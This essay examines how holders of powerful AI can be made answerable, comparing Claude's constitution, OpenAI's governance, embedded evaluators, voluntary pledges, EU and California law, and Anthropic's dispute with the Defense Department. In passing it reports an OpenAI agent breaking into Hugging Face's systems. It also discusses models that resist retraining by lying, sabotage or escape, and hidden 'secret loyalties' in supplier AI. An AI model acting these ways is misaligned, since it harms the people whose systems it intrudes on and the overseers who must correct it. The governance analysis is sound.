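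The case against keeping powerful AI in a few hands succeeds when the threat is vague or the restriction does little to reduce it. It also succeeds when the people in control would gain enough power to make the arrangement permanent, unless the alternative is even worse. Barak's historical examples are most relevant to models with no demonstrated dangers, while Bostrom's argument is most relevant to a specific ability, such as designing a pandemic virus. A government could therefore restrict that ability without giving a few people control of all advanced AI.

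Bostrom's argument supports limiting how many people can use a dangerous technology, but those people can still be made answerable to everyone else. If the elected council on the neighbouring island gives the manuals to a second team of five engineers, the chance that someone uses the poison rises from about 0.005% to 0.01%, but the islanders can then dismiss the first team without losing their water. Even if the council gave the manuals to 1,000 people, the risk would be only about 1%.

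## What would make the holders of powerful AI answerable?

If a few people are going to hold a dangerous technology, everyone else needs some way to hold them to account. In republican theory that way is contestation, in which people challenge a decision before someone who must answer them and can overturn it. For AI, this comes down to four questions:

- Can people outside find out what the holders are doing?
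- Must someone answer their objections?
- Can they stop the action or remove the holder?
- Does all this hold even if the holder no longer consents to it?

The last question covers the case of the kind master, who may let his slave complain, and may often give way, but only for as long as he likes. Suppose the five engineers invite an inspector to the plant, publish her reports and promise to resign if she finds fraud, while the neighbouring island's inspector works for the elected council. Both inspectors do the same job in a good year, but the five engineers can dismiss theirs in a bad one.

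### Can a company bind itself?

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which describes the character it wants them to have. The current version, published in January 2026, asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help with one "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". When someone is gaining power, Claude should consider whether they are doing so fairly and openly, and whether courts, elections or the press can check them. If Claude finds itself persuaded that one group's outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

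This responds directly to the danger of an AI workforce loyal to one leader, which the report on AI-enabled coups describes. If an Anthropic executive asked Claude to help rig an election, Claude should refuse. If he then tried to retrain it without the company's knowledge, Claude should stop treating him as someone with authority over it. But if the company decided through its official process to retrain Claude, Claude could object but should not lie, sabotage the work or escape to prevent it. Askell and Carlsmith have a good reason for this limit. Developers can't yet verify that a model's values are sound, so a model that resists correction would be dangerous too. Claude's refusals therefore protect the public much better against a rogue employee than against Anthropic as a whole.

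Another gap is that the constitution covers Claude models for general use, and Anthropic has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Askell and Carlsmith also admit that training may not produce the behaviour they describe.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, praises Claude's constitution as the most sophisticated document of its kind and singles out its encouragement of conscientious objection as the most striking feature. An article in Lawfare objects to the name, arguing that a constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, while Anthropic wrote this one mainly for Claude to read. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early to make the text hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions anyone has faced. He is probably right, but the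 document can't constrain Anthropic if Anthropic needs to keep rewriting it.

OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter. It said its primary duty was to humanity and that it would avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter left OpenAI to judge when these commitments applied.

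Since October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has controlled OpenAI's business. The foundation can appoint and remove the business's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the reorganisation after OpenAI made commitments to them about safety and control. These commitments are a stronger check than OpenAI's charter because public officials can act if the company breaks them. The foundation is a weaker check than its powers suggest because its board began with largely the same people as the company's.

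OpenAI's history also shows that the legal power to remove a company's leader may not be enough to make that leader answerable. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

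Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, draws lessons for AI from her time on the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its decisions about online content. Her title alludes to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. This worked because the sailors controlled the rope. A company's promise does not bind it in the same way if the company can revoke it.

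Such a promise can still do some good if it is public, because employees, customers and journalists then know what to look for, and the company may lose staff or sales if it breaks the promise. In republican terms, though, the promise reduces domination only as far as other people can penalize the company for breaking it; without that power, it only describes what the company currently intends to do.

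### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic's employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings.

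METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even so, the public learned things it could not have known without the evaluators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a gap between the public and private versions of that risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor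 of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement sounded more certain than the company was, though it wasn't false.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that it could not give the committee the unredacted report, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and might help other companies to speed up. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The worry about speeding up competitors is reasonable, and not only for commercial reasons. It is a reason not to publish the evidence, but it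 doesn't rule out letting a few legislators read it in confidence, as members of Congress once did with atomic secrets.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges wrote before METR's team had started work, and METR's later willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is some evidence of independence. But Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank can't order its supervisor to leave.

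Keeping evaluators financially independent is a further difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It has chosen the consulting firm Accenture, which helps businesses adopt AI, as another evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. A public body could tax AI companies and use the money to hire evaluators, so that no evaluator would have to please the company it was checking.

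OpenAI followed in November 2026 with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A month's delay to fix a security flaw would be sensible, but after six months the report could describe a model nobody uses any more.

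### A "morally binding" commitment

Governments can require what companies merely offer, but the US government has so far mostly chosen not to. The document that came out of the White House lunch of September 29, 2026 is one page long. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under its four points, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes them, each company should:

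- hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls work
- have an independent committee of its board receive the auditors' reports
- monitor its models during training and use, so that they don't break into other people's systems
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works

Trump said the joint commitment was "almost like a constitution". But the companies choose their own auditors, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump told reporters that the models were too complex for outsiders to examine easily, but said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the document as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. It does put six companies on record.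 Anthropic mentioned the commitment when it gave METR access, although Amodei had promised that access before the lunch.

Earlier promises had mixed results. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Researchers later scored 16 signatories on their public actions, and the six best scored at least 60%. On protecting their models' weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had excellent security without describing it publicly, but the public, to whom they had made the promise, could not tell whether they were keeping it.

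Companies have continued to sign AI pledges. In December 2026, several agreed to ten principles for responsible AI after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding law on frontier models. Companies that sell the most powerful ones in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict a model or order it off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

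California's law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety plans, follow them, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the state can't order a company to withdraw a model. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The largest European fine for the same company would be about $1.5 billion. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

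The EU and California laws both have gaps where the danger may be greatest. The EU's rules mostly apply once a company puts a model on the market, so they do much less about models a company keeps for itself. They also exempt systems used only for military or national security purposes. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the developers send summaries of these assessments to a state office, not to the public. The state laws may not last. Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Duball notes that Congress has also tried to override them.

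Lawsuits are another way to hold AI companies to account. After an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a public-interest group and a law firm brought a class action. They argue that the agent having acted by itself is no defence. A defendant has to respond to a lawsuit, and a judge can make it hand over documents. But courts usually act after the damage, and financial compensation does little to repair the loss of an election or a constitution. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that companies need liability, regulation and less pressure to race.

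### Anthropic and the Department of War

All these measures put a company on one side and the public on the other, but in early 2026 a company and a government each tried to limit what the other could do with AI.

The US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military came to use Claude on classified networks. Anthropic prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until the evening of February 27 to accept this term.

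Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that the company supported most military uses of AI, including partly autonomous weapons, but that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that kill without human oversight. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He added that the government was contradicting itself by threatening both to declare Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company provide Claude because the military needed it.

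The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal, or in weapons without human involvement. But it argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a commander could not phone a company for permission in the middle of an operation.

About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. After the deadline passed, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It said the contract contained limits much like Anthropic's, and after criticism OpenAI and the department added clearer wording about domestic surveillance.

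Anthropic sued in two courts in March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order and the designation before her. She found the government had probably punished the company illegally for criticising it in public, and noted that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, under a different law, while it considered the case. It thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the risk of judges managing military purchases during a war. Despite the dispute, Amodei was back at the White House for the lunch in September.

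The department had a strong democratic argument. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can decide which wars its software is used in has power that citizens can't vote away. People who liked Anthropic's two conditions might not like the next company's. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, as the department promptly did. Threatening to ruin the supplier goes much further. If a government can threaten any company that refuses its terms with ruin, no company can act as one of the "many hands".

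Anthropic's refusal was a weak check on the government because another supplier was ready within hours. Its main effect was to make the argument public. The courts were a stronger check on the government's retaliation, because a judge had to hear Anthropic's complaint and could suspend the decision. But that protected Anthropic, not the people whose records the government might buy. They need Congress to change the law on buying records, which neither side in the dispute could do.

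### Spreading AI and changing what it obeys

Some proposals focus more on giving others powerful AI than on overseeing its current holders. One would give courts, legislators and opposition parties the same frontier models as the president's staff. The neighbouring island's second team of engineers serves this purpose, because it can check the first team's figures. The objection is that equal access doesn't mean equal ability, because an agency with more computing power can run far more copies. Each additional user also makes theft or misuse a little more likely, which is the safety case against wide access.

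Governments could also buy critical systems from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of having hidden a secret loyalty in its AI, independently of the others. If there are three suppliers and every order needs approval from at least two of their systems, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.1%. But if each supplier runs a third of the country's drones and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 6%. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if their systems have to agree, or if the others can defeat a corrupt one. The suppliers also need to be independent, because companies that trained their models on one another's output might share a flaw.

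In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order them to break it. Otherwise, people could employ "AI henchmen" that are perfectly loyal and have no fear of prison. The scholars think lawful design is particularly important for agents that work for the government. Such agents would refuse to help a president who illegally cancelled an election, as many soldiers might.

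The main objection is that a ruler may also control the law. Much of what dictators do is legal in their own countries, because they wrote the laws or appointed the judges. Law-following AI would enforce a bad law more reliably than reluctant officials. Laws are also vague, so somebody has to decide how an agent should read them before a court has ruled. The proposal is most useful where courts are independent and a leader tries to get around them, and it does little once the leader controls the courts. It also has the same weakness as Claude's constitution, since whoever can retrain the agent can make it stop following the law.

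Releasing a model's weights is the one way to spread control of AI that clearly doesn't depend on the holder's continued consent, because the maker can't take the weights back. This is also the main objection to open-weight models, since one might turn out to help people make weapons. Citizens also can't learn from open models what a company is doing with a stronger model that it keeps to itself.

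Holding AI companies answerable requires insiders to report problems. Duball relays a New York Times report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that these went unheeded. California now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage them. An engineer who comes across a problem by accident may have less protection. Whistleblowers can also reveal information that should stay secret, which is a reason to give them a trusted official to go to as well as a newspaper. A more basic problem is that when AI does most of a company's work, fewer people will be in a position to notice something wrong.

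### How the measures compare

| Measure | Can outsiders find out? | Must someone answer them? | Can they stop it or remove the holder? | Does it hold without the holder's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Partly | No | Only if Claude refuses | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Partly | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | Partly | Partly, to two attorneys general | Partly, through the board | Partly |
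| Embedded evaluators | Partly, with redactions | No | No | No |
| White House commitment | No | No, only company boards get reports | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly | Yes, to the Commission | Yes, on the European market | Yes |
| California's law | Partly | Partly, to the state | No, it can only fine | Yes |
| Lawsuits | Partly | Yes | Sometimes, usually late | Yes |
| A supplier's refusal | Partly | No | Only if rivals refuse too | Yes, if courts protect the supplier |
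| Shared access to models | Partly | No | No | Only if a law requires it |
| Several suppliers | No | No | Yes, if they can block one another | Only if a law requires it |
| Law-following AI | No | No | Partly | Only if others control its training |
| Open-weight models | No | No | No, but people have an alternative | Yes, after release |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, if someone speaks | No | No | Yes |

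The entries are judgments, and a reader might reasonably move some of them by a step. The voluntary measures are best at helping people find out what the holder is doing, and worst when the holder stops cooperating. The laws bind companies that would rather ignore them, but officials may not understand what a company is doing well enough to use their powers. Evaluators such as METR could give officials that understanding if a law guaranteed their access and let them show an official everything they found.

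All the entries also depend on courts and governments remaining stronger than the company. An order to withdraw a model is hard to enforce against someone whose AI can defeat the police, so these measures have to work before anyone has such an AI.

### Did anyone agree to this?

Some critics think democracies should ask whether to let companies pursue AGI at all before asking how to supervise them. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal raised this question in *AGI and Democracy* (2024), an essay for Harvard's Ash Center. The philosopher Émile Torres complains that a few companies are gambling with everyone's future without anyone else's consent.

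A literal demand for everyone's consent is too strong. Nobody asked the whole world before introducing cars or the internet, and letting any one person veto a technology would block almost all of them. The same requirement could block a ban on AGI, since someone with an incurable disease might not consent to waiting longer for a cure. Estlund pointed out, in arguing about experts, that most people have never consented to their government either.

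The complaint is much stronger as a demand for a public decision. Opponents of a dam or a nuclear power station can elect a legislature that refuses permission, and whoever loses the vote can campaign to reverse it. No national legislature has voted on whether companies may build a superintelligence. The companies decided to try, and governments are discussing safeguards while the work goes on.

Using a chatbot to plan a holiday does not mean agreeing to be ruled by its successor, though a company can argue that people accept its products by using them. It can also argue that elected governments have had years to forbid the research and have chosen not to. That is better evidence of permission, but still not very good evidence when companies withhold most of what legislators would need to judge the research. If one country forbids it, another might take the lead, which is a reason to seek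 an international agreement, but the decision is still a public one.

The timing of that decision matters more for AGI than for a dam, because a later parliament can still drain a dam that turns out to be a mistake. If an AGI made its owner impossible to remove, the public's only chance to refuse it would have been before anyone built it.
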